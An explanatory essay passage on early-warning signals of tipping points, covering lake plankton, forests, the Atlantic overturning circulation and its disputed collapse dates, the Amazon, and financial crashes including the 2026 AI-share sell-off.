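O'Brien and colleagues conclude that critical transitions are uncommon and that predictive ecology should move away from the concept. Critical transitions were rare among their plankton records, but most of the reported regime shifts involved one. Earlier researchers had reported regime shifts in four of the nine lakes, and in three of these (Kasumigaura, Kinneret and Washington) either the algae or the zooplankton, but not both, went through a critical transition. The only other critical transition was in Lake Monona, which had no reported regime shift.

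Broader studies also give the sceptics some support. O'Brien and colleagues cite work on algae in shallow lakes and a global analysis of how ecosystems respond to stress. Neither found consistent signs of alternative states or thresholds.

In *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), Rocha, Schill and colleagues accept that many lakes don't fit the theory of alternative stable states, but argue that the data may be inadequate. The theory concerns a slow outside driver, such as the inflow of nutrients, whereas most records contain only the concentration of nutrients in the water, which depends partly on processes within the lake. If sediment releases phosphorus after a collapse, phosphorus and algae will jump together, so a plot of one against the other may look smooth even if the inflow had crossed a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues also used concentrations,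 so their test could have missed some critical transitions.

Rocha and colleagues cite the Regime Shifts Database as positive evidence. It has more than 3,500 case studies of over 30 types of shift, but it includes only cases for which researchers have proposed a clear feedback, and it can't show how many ecosystems under similar pressure changed gradually. The rainfall thresholds for forest and savanna are better evidence. Forest becomes savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna becomes forest only when it rises to about 2,000, so either can persist between those levels.

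Rocha and colleagues add that a system could show hysteresis under new conditions even if it has so far changed gradually. This is true in theory, but it means that no record of gradual change could rule out a future tipping point. The base rate of critical transitions in nature remains unknown. To estimate it, researchers would need to measure the drivers directly, including after they have fallen back, and few monitoring programmes have done this for long enough.

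### Other lakes, the sea and two Hawaiian birds

O'Brien and colleagues mention two earlier tests on long-term records, by Burthe and others (2016) and Gsell and colleagues (2016). Both tests used only traditional sliding-window indicators, which O'Brien and colleagues say predicted change poorly. Gsell and colleagues studied five freshwater ecosystems whose shifts researchers already understood well. Some signal appeared before most of the shifts, but the four indicators seldom agreed.

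A marine record shows the same disagreement. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* examines two groups of copepods, small crustaceans in the plankton, before a regime shift in 1988. The standard deviation of one group, *Pseudocalanus acuspes*, rose strongly two years before the shift but stayed within its historical range. The standard deviation of the other, *Acartia*, left its historical range only after the shift. Autocorrelation fell in both groups, whereas critical slowing down should raise it.

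At Erhai, too, variance rose while autocorrelation fell, and researchers interpreted this as flickering and therefore as a successful warning. If either a rise or a fall in autocorrelation can count as a warning once the shift has happened, analysts can easily find successes in hindsight. A fair test would require them to say beforehand which pattern they expect.

The Hawaiʻi creeper and the Hawaiʻi ʻākepa are endangered forest birds that live in a wildlife refuge in Hawaii, where the Japanese white-eye, an introduced competitor, began to multiply in 2000. Some researchers argued that the native birds then started to decline, while others found stable or increasing numbers. Rozek, Camp and Reed (2017), in *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, looked for warning signals in annual population estimates from 1987 to 2012.

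They found no consistent rise in variance, autocorrelation or skewness, and no Kendall's tau above 0.43. Only one of the 18 trends they tested was clearly positive, which is about what chance would produce. Neither population had collapsed, so the lack of a warning may have been correct. But the windows contained only 6 or 13 annual values. Even with 13, an autocorrelation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.26, so the tests could have missed a considerable slowing. The population counts are therefore better evidence than the absence of a signal that the birds were safe.

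### Forests and the ranking of ecosystems

Forests are among the most studied ecosystems in this field because satellites repeatedly measure the greenness of millions of places. O'Brien and colleagues list work by Rogers and others (2018) on tree deaths in boreal North America among the few successes in natural settings.

Satellite data also support a more modest use of the signals, which is to rank similar forests by resilience. Dakos and colleagues argue that researchers can do this even if nobody can tell how close a forest is to a threshold. Managers could then use "resilience maps" to decide which places to protect first. Their examples include a 2022 study by Forzieri and others. Ranking doesn't require predicting a date of collapse or setting an alarm level, and it can use data from many places instead of one short record.

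But ranking forests by autocorrelation can put them in the wrong order of resilience. Suppose one forest recovers at a rate of 0.5 a month and its weather fluctuations don't persist, which gives a monthly autocorrelation of 0.61. A second forest recovers faster, at 0.7 a month, but its dry or wet spells persist, fading at a rate of 1 a month. The formula for red noise gives the second forest an autocorrelation of 0.80, so the map would wrongly show it as less resilient than the first.

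Dakos and colleagues suggest computing the same indicators for the driver, such as rainfall. If rainfall shows the same pattern, the weather probably explains the signal. This check works only if the forest doesn't affect rainfall, but trees in the Amazon help create their own rain by returning moisture to the air. Dakos and colleagues note that the Amazon's three "1-in-100-year" droughts since 2005 also alter the signals.

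Changes in instruments can also create a false trend. Suppose a forest's real fluctuations have a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and an old sensor adds random errors with a variance of 1. The measured autocorrelation is then 0.40. If a new sensor cuts the error variance to 0.25, the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.64, although the forest has not changed. The measured variance falls from 2 to 1.25 at the same time, so Dakos and colleagues recommend checking whether the two indicators move in opposite directions.

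Even a correct ranking of recovery rates may not show which forest is in most danger. Slow-growing trees recover slowly even when they are safe, so the ranking is only meaningful between forests with similar species and climates. In the yeast model, a population could also recover faster while becoming less able to survive a large loss. Similarly, a forest that recovers quickly from ordinary dry months might still die in an exceptional drought.

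Ranking has to pass the same test as warning signals. The AUC measures how well a signal ranks cases, and in the honey bee study it was close to chance. Ranking works better when researchers measure recovery directly in closely matched systems, as they did with cyanobacteria under different light levels and marsh plants under different amounts of flooding. For forests, the most convincing evidence would be a map made before a drought that correctly predicted where the most trees would die. Rocha and colleagues mention a global collection of field observations of forest die-off from 1,303 plots, which could help test this.

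O'Brien and colleagues also favour measuring resilience, but with methods that don't assume a critical transition is approaching. They cite work by Ushio and others, who estimated how strongly the species in a fish community affected one another and used the estimates to identify when the community was vulnerable. A loss of stability can matter to a manager whether or not a threshold lies ahead.

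How much a ranking helps depends on how the manager would otherwise choose lakes to protect. Suppose 15% of a large group of lakes will tip and there is money to protect 100 lakes. Choosing at random would include about 15 that will tip. Choosing among lakes flagged by the most persistent combination of genera would include about 20, if its yearly error rates held for whole lakes. Choosing among lakes flagged by EWSNet would include about 17, if its monthly error rates on the original data also held.

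## Climate records and the Atlantic overturning circulation

Managers can compare one forest with another, but climate scientists looking for warning signals in the Atlantic Ocean have only one system to study. They have a single modern record, about 150 years long, and traces in mud and ice of shifts that happened thousands or millions of years ago.

### Abrupt shifts in the distant past

In 2008, Dakos and others found rising autocorrelation before eight ancient climate shifts. One was the end of "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, when a tropical climate gave way to an icehouse one. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes the result for this shift, based on sediment cores from the tropical Pacific, as an excellent prediction. But like most case studies, all eight analyses started from a shift that was already known to have happened.

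In 2010 Ditlevsen and Johnsen argued that another group of shifts had come without warning. During the last ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly more than twenty times, often by around 10°C within decades, and then cooled more slowly. In a detailed Greenland ice core, Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no rise in variance and autocorrelation before these warmings, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, in which case theory predicts little or no warning.

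Both findings can be right, because most of the eight shifts in the 2008 study were of other kinds, such as the ends of ice ages and the drying of North Africa. The dispute about the Greenland warmings is still open. Boers reported in 2018 that fast fluctuations grew before several of these warmings, but Hummel, Boers and Rypdal compared several Greenland ice cores in 2025 and called the signals inconclusive.

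Models and ancient records link these warmings to switches in the Atlantic overturning circulation, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) point out in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. If chance alone could switch the circulation during the ice age, a future collapse might also come without warning. But greenhouse gases are now pushing the climate steadily in one direction, which makes a gradual loss of stability more plausible than it was then.

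### From a trend to a date

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser. If meltwater dilutes the northern ocean, less water sinks, so the current weakens and brings less salt north. Because of this positive feedback, oceanographers suspect that the circulation has a second, much weaker state.

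Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, a very short record for detecting early-warning signals. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, added fresh water to the ocean in a climate model until the circulation collapsed. Autocorrelation and variance gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

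Researchers therefore use indirect measures, or "fingerprints", mostly computed from sea-surface temperatures. When the circulation weakens, it brings less heat to the ocean south of Greenland, which should then cool relative to the rest of the world.

Boers (2021) looked for slowing recovery in eight fingerprints of the circulation, computed from temperature and salinity. He estimated the fraction by which a deviation changes by the next measurement. For example, if a deviation of 1°C shrinks on average to 0.8°C, the measure is −0.2. It rises towards zero as recovery slows. His method also allows for changes in how persistent the disturbances are. He found that the circulation had lost stability over the past century and might be close to a critical transition, but he did not give a date.

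Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen did. (Peter Ditlevsen also co-wrote the 2010 paper on shifts without warning.) Their fingerprint, which covers 1870 to 2020, is the monthly temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region of circling currents south of Greenland, minus twice the global average. They subtract the global average to remove the effect of global warming, and double it because they estimate that the gyre would otherwise warm about twice as fast as the world's oceans.

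They then assume that the circulation follows the fold equation, and that the driver did not change until some year and has since moved towards the threshold at a constant speed. The straight line they fit to the squared recovery rate in sliding windows begins to fall in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057.

Their preferred method fits the equation to the whole record at once, without windows. It finds the parameter values, including the tipping year, that make the record most probable. The estimated tipping year is 2065. To find the uncertainty, they simulated 1,000 records from the fitted equation and estimated the year again from each, which gave a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109.

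These figures are the third version. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint of April 2023 gave an interval of 2034 to 2128, and the article published that July gave 2025 to 2095. In 2025 their *Author Correction* reported a coding error, found by Anders Gantzhorn Kristensen, that had shifted the estimate by eight years. The estimated date is only when the driver reaches the threshold, and noise could tip the circulation earlier.

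### Objections to the date

The most basic objection is that the method assumes a tipping point, so it can give a tipping date even for a system that has none. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 10,000 records generated from a system that cannot tip, but whose average drifted and whose disturbances became more persistent. The Ditlevsens' preferred method gave a tipping date for every record, and extrapolating the autocorrelation gave one for about three quarters. Extrapolating Boers's more robust measure still gave one for about half, because noise will tilt the estimate of a flat trend towards the threshold half the time. A significance test would show that this last trend is not real, but extrapolation extends a trend whether or not it is significant.

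Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation fits the Atlantic record well, but Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) show in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* that an equation without a collapse fits at least as well. They added a cubic term, which allows a tipping point without requiring one, and the fitted equation predicted that the circulation would continue to weaken smoothly. They then used it to simulate 1,000 records. About three quarters passed the Ditlevsens' test for a significant rise in variance and autocorrelation, and the Ditlevsens' method typically predicted a collapse around the middle of this century, even though the simulated circulation never collapsed. The Atlantic record therefore can't be used to determine whether the circulation will collapse or weaken smoothly.

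Morr and colleagues also found that the 95% interval is too narrow even if the fold equation is correct. A 95% interval should contain the true year at least 95% of the time, whatever that year is. In simulations where the true year was 3924, the intervals from the original code almost never contained it. Much of the narrowness comes from a penalty the Ditlevsens placed on one parameter. Without it, the same record and equation give an interval of 2042 to 2834, or 2042 to 5108 with the critics' improved code. The early end hardly changes. If the fold equation holds, the record therefore contains some evidence against a collapse in the next few years but very little about how late one might come.

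The choice of fingerprint matters about as much. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen report that subtracting the global average once, as earlier researchers did, rather than twice moves the estimate from 2065 to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. To check the factor of two, Morr and colleagues looked at the Pacific at similar latitudes and found that it had warmed only 1.02 times as fast as the global ocean. They also report that the Ditlevsens left out a step in weighting the data by area and included places covered by sea ice. Once they corrected these problems, the fingerprint no longer passed the Ditlevsens' initial test for high variance and autocorrelation.

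Another common fingerprint compares temperatures in the northern and southern Atlantic. In a 2023 preprint, Ben-Yami and colleagues found that this fingerprint sometimes gives no tipping date. They add that the subpolar gyre may have its own tipping point, so a genuine signal there might warn of a regional shift instead of a collapse of the whole circulation.

Gaps in the early data can also create a false signal. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the dataset that the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values pulled towards the average. This reduces the early variance, so the variance rises as measurements become more common, even if the ocean doesn't change. When Morr and colleagues applied the method to two datasets that fill the gaps differently, the estimated dates ranged over thousands of years.

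Finally, a predicted date of collapse depends on how the driver changes in future. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen note that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen almost linearly. Ben-Yami and colleagues reply that this rise would stay linear only in an extreme scenario with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. Air pollution also probably slowed the weakening of the circulation in recent decades, which complicates the past trend.

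Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had already acknowledged some of these limits, writing that their result assumes an approximately correct model, that the true uncertainty is larger and that the collapse might be only partial. They still argued that nobody should ignore such clear indicators. Their 2026 work on mixed measurements partly answers the criticism of fingerprints, because in that model, measuring the wrong variable makes the threshold look further away than it is. A poor fingerprint therefore doesn't justify dismissing the risk, but it can't support a predicted date for the collapse.

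Boers has defended his 2021 result in a published reply to a critique titled *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*. He also co-authored both papers against the Ditlevsens' date. These positions are consistent, since Morr and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dispute that the circulation may have lost stability or that it could collapse.

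### Why a trend is easier to support than a date

The Ditlevsens' own fitted values show how quickly a small error in a trend becomes a large error in a date. They imply a monthly autocorrelation of about 0.77 before 1924. Suppose an analyst also knows the autocorrelation in a 50-year window centred on 1995, and draws a straight line through the two squared recovery rates:

| Autocorrelation around 1995 | Year in which the recovery rate reaches zero |
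|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2033 |
| 0.84 | 2057 |
| 0.82 | 2104 |
| 0.80 | 2227 |

The autocorrelation has risen in every row, but in the last row by little more than one standard error. With 50 years of monthly data, the standard error is about 0.02, enough to move the date from 2057 to 2104. The Ditlevsens' analysis also uses the variance and the rest of the record, so it is less fragile than this two-point version. But Ben-Yami and colleagues found that even in simulations of a perfect fold with a steady driver, dates extrapolated from autocorrelation were widely scattered and tended to be too early. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) likewise reports large errors and biases in dates extrapolated from variance or autocorrelation.

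Researchers can conclude from a trend that stability has declined without knowing the shape of the fold, the future speed of the driver or even whether a threshold exists. They still need a suitable variable and consistent data.

Research on the Greenland ice sheet has the same limit. In 2021 Boers and Rypdal found signs of critical slowing down in the central-western part of the ice sheet, and the simple model they fitted had a threshold that recent temperatures may already have passed. Ben-Yami and colleagues warn against treating this as the ice sheet's real threshold or using it to predict a tipping date.

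### The evidence on the Atlantic by late 2026

Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, looked for a warning sign in the physics of the circulation. They added fresh water to the ocean in a complex climate model until the circulation collapsed. Before the collapse, the amount of fresh water the circulation carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum. They concluded from reconstructions of the real ocean that the circulation is on its way to tipping. The standard indicators were less dependable in the simulation because their results depended on the period analysed.

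Smolders (2024), in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse*, used salinity near that boundary to produce a second dated forecast. It puts the collapse between 2037 and 2064, with a 59% probability (plus or minus 17 points) of collapse before 2050. The forecast avoids the subpolar temperature fingerprint, but its choice of variable relies on a single climate model. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) rejects the evidence from the new freshwater indicator too. Its reanalysis of the short historical series found no sign of an imminent collapse, though it stresses that this does not rule one out.

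The case for a loss of stability has become somewhat stronger. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models. The models match the observed signal only at warming above the Paris Agreement goal, which suggests that they make the circulation too stable. An abrupt northward shift of the Gulf Stream may also be a visible precursor of collapse. In a detailed ocean simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a slower northward drift since 1993.

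Climate models consistently project that the circulation will weaken this century. A study described in climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) projects a decline to around half its strength by 2100 under currently expected emissions. Model results differ on whether it would collapse. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) subjected 34 models to extreme warming or fresh water. The circulation did not collapse completely in any of them, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. In a model used in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed by a common definition, but it recovered promptly when the climate cooled, so the change was large but showed no hysteresis.

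*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) reports model simulations in which the circulation's stability depended on how fast carbon dioxide rose. When it rose by only 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation remained stable up to 5.5°C of global warming, because the surface and deep ocean had time to adjust together. When it rose faster, the circulation collapsed at about 2°C. If the real ocean behaves this way, analysts cannot date a collapse by extending a trend line to a fixed threshold, and the future speed of emissions matters as much as the current trend.

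Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that the circulation may have more than two states. In a simple model with separate western and eastern basins in the north, water can stop sinking in one basin while it continues to sink in the other. Slowing down would then indicate a coming change, but not whether the collapse would be partial or full. He also points out that forecasters of a human-caused collapse can't test their method on earlier examples, because there are none.

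Researchers can also estimate probabilities from many simulations instead of extrapolating a single record. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a simple model in which random changes in freshwater gave a 15% chance of a partial collapse within 100 years. This estimate depends heavily on the model, but it covers a fixed period and doesn't assume that a collapse is coming.

### False signals from sea ice and satellites

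A real trend in recovery can also occur without a tipping point. Wagner and Eisenman (2015) simulated the loss of Arctic sea ice in a simplified climate model that has none. The ice loss never accelerated abruptly, but the autocorrelation of summer ice area still rose as the climate warmed.

Heat storage can explain this. Open water takes longer to warm and cool than thin ice, so temperature disturbances last longer as the ice retreats. If the system's heat capacity doubles, the recovery rate α halves, say from 1 to 0.5, and the autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.61. But each random push changes the temperature half as much, so σ also halves and the variance σ²/2α falls by half. In Wagner and Eisenman's model, too, the variance fell while the autocorrelation rose, so requiring both to rise would have avoided this false alarm. However, they show that a similar mechanism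 can raise both indicators when the system has no tipping point it could physically reach.

Changes of instrument create another kind of false signal. Long satellite records usually combine several sensors, which technicians adjust so that their averages match. But the variance and autocorrelation can still change from one sensor to the next, as in the forest sensor example. Smith and colleagues (2023) tested this with artificial data and satellite records of vegetation, and found that the bias is usually worse when researchers combine results for a whole region than when they look at one location.

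Averaging reduces only random errors, so it can make an error shared by every location look significant. Suppose a new sensor raises the autocorrelation by 0.03 everywhere. At one location with 60 monthly values and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11, so the increase would go unnoticed. Averaged over 1,000 independent locations, the standard error falls to about 0.0035, and the same increase looks like overwhelming evidence that the region is losing resilience. Neighbouring locations aren't independent, so the actual effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

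### The Amazon rainforest

The best-known positive result from satellite data is for the Amazon, where Boulton, Lenton and Boers reported in 2022 that more than three quarters of the rainforest had lost resilience since the early 2000s. They inferred this from rising autocorrelation in a microwave measure of vegetation. The loss was greater in drier areas and near human activity, which supports their interpretation because there is no obvious reason why a change of sensor alone would affect those places more.

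The result is still open to the objections about instruments. The three researchers behind it take those objections seriously, since they also co-wrote the 2023 study with Smith. Ben-Yami and colleagues note that satellites provide several measures of vegetation, and that it is hard to know which best reflects the forest's stability. The driver is also unclear, because dry-season length and deforestation matter as well as total rainfall. Predicting a date for the Amazon's collapse would therefore involve many of the same problems as predicting one for the Atlantic circulation.

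Even a real loss of resilience would not show how much forest is at risk. Lohmann describes theoretical work in which a large ecosystem does not collapse all at once, because vegetation can form patches as water becomes scarce or survive in some regions after disappearing from others.

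## Financial crashes

Financial markets have the long, dense records that climate science lacks. Daily values of the Dow Jones index of large American companies go back more than a century, and some currency records include every trade. But investors act on forecasts, which makes any warning harder to test.

### Rising variance before crashes, and before no crash

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for warning signals before the stock market crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They used the Dow Jones for all four crashes, the S&P 500 and the technology-heavy NASDAQ for the last three, and the main German and British indices for 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they used about four years of daily prices ending at the market's peak, so that the fall couldn't create a signal. They removed the trend from the prices, computed the indicators in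 500-day windows, and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the indicators rose or fell over the last 250 days.

Autocorrelation showed at most a weak trend before each crash. Variance rose before all of them, though the statistical support was weaker for the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the 1987 and 2008 crashes. Guttal and colleagues also split the fluctuations into slow and fast waves. Near a tipping point, the slow waves should grow most, but both grew about equally.

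They then searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for every period with a tau above 0.9 and found 16:

| What followed | Number | Year the signal began |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four major crashes | 5 | 1926, 1929, 1986, 1995, 2008 |
| A smaller crisis | 4 | 1906, 1937, 1973, 1983 |
| No known crisis | 7 | 1916, 1946, 1951, 1954, 1959, 1966, 1990 |

Nine of the 16 signals came before a crisis, but some of these were counted as successes on lenient terms. The 1926 signal ended more than two years before the 1929 crash. The 1995 signal lasted over four years before the crash of 2000, so an investor who sold when it began would have missed most of the boom. The 1983 signal, in an American index, counts as a success because of a crisis in Israel. Guttal and colleagues report that no known crash came without a signal, but they built their list of crises from the signals, so it would leave out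 any smaller crisis that had none.

The signals' link with the four major crashes is still probably more than luck. The signals cover about 22 of the 115 years, or 19%. If they were scattered at random, the chance of all four crashes falling during a signal, or within days of its end, would be 0.19⁴, or about 0.1%. This figure is too low if the crashes influenced the choice of window or alarm level.

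Guttal and colleagues also reported that in September 2015 variability was rising strongly in the NASDAQ and the German index, but not in the other three indices. They wrote that a continued rise over the next few months could indicate an impending crisis. Shares fell in early 2016, but there was no crash like the one in 2008.

### Are crashes critical transitions?

Guttal and colleagues conclude that crashes are not critical transitions. They propose that random shocks to the market grow stronger until one tips it into a crash, while the market still recovers from small disturbances as fast as before. Stronger shocks would raise the variance but not the autocorrelation, and make a shift much more likely even if the driver stayed the same.

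Another explanation also fits the data. Slow recovery makes prices predictable, and traders who can profit from that predictability remove it. Suppose a share worth €100 drops to €90 by accident, and such gaps usually close by a tenth each day. Anyone who knows this can buy at €90 and expect to gain €1 by tomorrow. Buyers will therefore push the price up today until no predictable gain is left. The result is close to a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of the previous one.

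In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) point out that asset prices have a lag-1 autocorrelation close to 1 even in normal times. In the standard theory, a system's autocorrelation reaches 1 only at a tipping point.

Removing the trend lowers the autocorrelation, but the new value may depend mainly on the analyst's smoothing. If a price follows a random walk and the analyst subtracts a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards the current price each day, the remaining fluctuations have an autocorrelation of exactly 0.9. If the average moves a fifth of the way, the autocorrelation is 0.8. The smoothing alone determines these values, so they give no information about the market's stability.

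Traders can profit from autocorrelation in share prices, and their trades tend to remove it. A market could therefore lose stability without any visible rise in autocorrelation. The lack of such a rise before a crash is weak evidence against a critical transition, although it is good evidence that the standard test fails on share prices. Variance can still carry information because traders can't remove it in the same way. Someone who knows that tomorrow's price change will be large still doesn't know whether to buy or sell.

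### Signals that come and go with the method

*Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) describes both slowing down and flickering before market breakdowns. *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, 2016) reports mixed results for the 2008 crisis in ten European exchanges and the United States.

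The length of the record alone can reverse a result. Diks and colleagues studied four crises, analyzing both the last 200 and the last 500 trading days before each one. In the S&P 500 before the 2008 crisis, the standard deviation fell steadily over the 200-day record (tau of −0.76) but rose over the 500-day record (0.76). Before the crash of October 1987, autocorrelation rose over the 200-day record (0.78) but fell over the 500-day record (−0.57).

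Diks and colleagues compared these trends with 1,000 artificial records. They ran 36 tests, covering six price and risk series, two record lengths and three indicators. About two tests should be significant at the 5% level by chance, and two were. One showed autocorrelation rising before the 1987 crash. They traced the other result to a change in the distribution of the data and dismissed it as spurious.

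Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that many failures to detect these signals came from measuring too rarely. They studied the exchange rates of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the Japanese yen, and counted a signal only when autocorrelation, variance and the share of slow fluctuations all rose together and ended unusually high. Using prices taken every 15 or 30 seconds, they found many signals, including some up to three days before the Australian dollar's sharpest fall, on 6 October 2008. The signals became unreliable when the prices were more than about two minutes apart. Three days of trading contain 17,280 prices at 15-second intervals but only 12 at six-hour intervals.

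Sparse data can hide a signal, but this test exaggerates the effect. To compare all the intervals, Wen and colleagues had to use 25-day windows, in which a three-day signal is easily lost. Sparse data also can't fully explain the results for share prices, because Guttal and colleagues found no slowing down in one-minute data for several of the crashes they studied.

The signals in the 15- and 30-second data have other problems. Wen and colleagues chose the settings that best detected large moves in the same records, and they tested significance against shuffled data, which makes ordinary trends look unusual. A large move, defined as one in the top 5%, was between 1.7 and 12 times as likely soon after a signal as without one. This is probably partly because turbulent periods in markets tend to persist, which a trader could use but which doesn't require a tipping point.

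*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) looked for warning signals before seven crashes in Bitcoin futures, both in the price and in measures of borrowing and trading. People often trade these futures with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically sells the borrowers' holdings, which pushes the price down further. The paper tested 39 combinations of settings for each crash. Before the October 2025 crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and trading but not in the price. This finding failed its first test on new data, from the August 2024 crash, before which autocorrelation rose mainly in the price.

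The price's autocorrelation rose in at least two thirds of the settings before five of the seven crashes, and in 10% or fewer before the other two. Those two followed sudden news about tariffs, and theory predicts no critical slowing down before an external shock. But Garcia Seuma did not compare these results with ordinary trading periods. If autocorrelation is equally likely to rise or fall in an ordinary period, there is a 23% chance that it would rise in at least five of seven such periods.

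### Warnings from networks of banks and traders

Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli report a more encouraging result in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (2013). They used 44 quarterly records from 1998 to 2008 that show which Dutch banks had lent to which others. The number of banks and loans barely changed as the 2008 crisis began, so they looked at the pattern of lending, such as how many pairs of banks had lent to each other.

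The study compared this pattern with random networks. When the random networks matched only the real network's number of banks and loans, the pattern changed abruptly in 2008, too late for a warning. When each bank in the random networks also kept its real number of lenders and borrowers, the pattern began to drift in early 2005, three years before the crisis. The second comparison is more realistic because it accounts for differences in bank size.

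This signal avoids the problem with prices, because traders can't easily profit from a slow change in confidential lending links. But Squartini and colleagues studied only one network before one crisis, and they knew when the crisis came. They had no comparison network to show how often such drifts occur without a crisis. The signal also disappears when analysts reconstruct the network from each bank's totals, as regulators often have to.

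Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, used similarly detailed data on orders at the Tokyo Stock Exchange from November 2019 to December 2020. They picked the five days on which price fluctuations had grown most since the day before. For each day, they selected the traders whose activity had become more variable before the other four, then checked whether those traders' activity also became more variable before that day. It tended to do so several days ahead, most clearly in January and August, but the results for March, during the COVID-19 shock, were hard to interpret. The January day came just before a scheduled settlement date, so traders may simply have been preparing for it. Five days are also too few to establish a false positive rate.

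Early-warning signals look less reliable when they are scored on every day, calm or turbulent. *Early Warning Signs of Financial Market Turmoils* (2020) tests three indicators on the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2016. Each comes from a different simulated market and predicted turmoil well in that simulation. In the real index, the two based on variance were somewhat better than chance at predicting the start of a turbulent period one day ahead. None of the three was clearly better than chance 7 or 28 days ahead. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance, for slowing-down indicators computed from small investors' trades.

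These results are compatible with those of Guttal and colleagues. A rise in variance that lasts a year or more can mark a period when crashes are more likely, without helping to predict the week when one will start.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

AI-related shares fell sharply in October and November 2026. The NASDAQ closed at a record on 6 October. On 5 November it dropped 5.5%, to almost 12% below that record, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *美股AI板块遭抛售*). The S&P 500 fell 4.4% the same day, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By 20 November, the S&P 500 was also more than 10% below its peak, and the NASDAQ had lost all its gains for the year (Troise and Veiga, 2026, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*).

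As of early December, nobody appears to have published a test of variance or autocorrelation in these shares before the fall. The closest available figure is the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next month. It was about 16.6 on 4 November, before jumping 70% to 28.2 the next day. A value of 16.6 implies a typical daily move of about 1%, so investors weren't expecting anything like a 4.4% fall. But one value isn't enough to tell whether variability had been rising, and the VIX covers the whole index, not just AI shares.

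Three days before the peak, Duprey (2026) warned in *Is the AI Bull Market About to Crash?* that investors had borrowed a large amount of money to buy shares. The amount borrowed is not a measure of variability, and one well-timed warning doesn't show how often similar warnings fail.

The fall in prices doesn't prove a regime shift. Investors may have adjusted to news about data centres and to higher borrowing costs, and prices can recover. Proving a regime shift would require evidence of a lasting change in how the system works, such as lenders still refusing to finance data centres long after prices had settled.

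### Warnings that change what they predict

Diks and colleagues call market participants "atoms that can think" and suggest that a warning could cause a panic and bring on the crisis it predicts. A bank run is the simplest example. Suppose a bank holds €100 million in deposits, keeps €10 million in cash and has lent out the rest in long-term loans. It is safe as long as depositors withdraw no more than a tenth of their money at once. A credible public warning could be the shock that leads them to withdraw a fifth. The bank would then have to sell loans quickly at a loss, which would give the other depositors a reason to withdraw too.

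A published warning can make a worthless indicator look accurate by causing the failures it predicts. Suppose 2% of 1,000 banks will fail anyway, and an indicator flags 100 banks at random. If the warning causes a fatal run on 30% of the flagged banks that would otherwise have survived, about 31 of the 100 will fail, compared with 18 of the other 900. The flagged banks will have failed more than 15 times as often as the others, even though they were chosen at random.

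A warning can also prevent the event. A regulator might make banks hold more cash, or investors might reduce their borrowing before prices fall. If the crash then doesn't come, the alarm looks false. Suppose 20 of 100 markets are heading for a crash, and an indicator raises an alarm for 16 of them and for 8 of the other 80. Its recorded performance depends on how people respond:

| Response to the alarms | Crashes that had an alarm | False positive rate | Alarms followed by a crash |
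|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 16 of 20 | 10% | 67% |
| Action prevents half the crashes | 8 of 12 | 18% | 33% |
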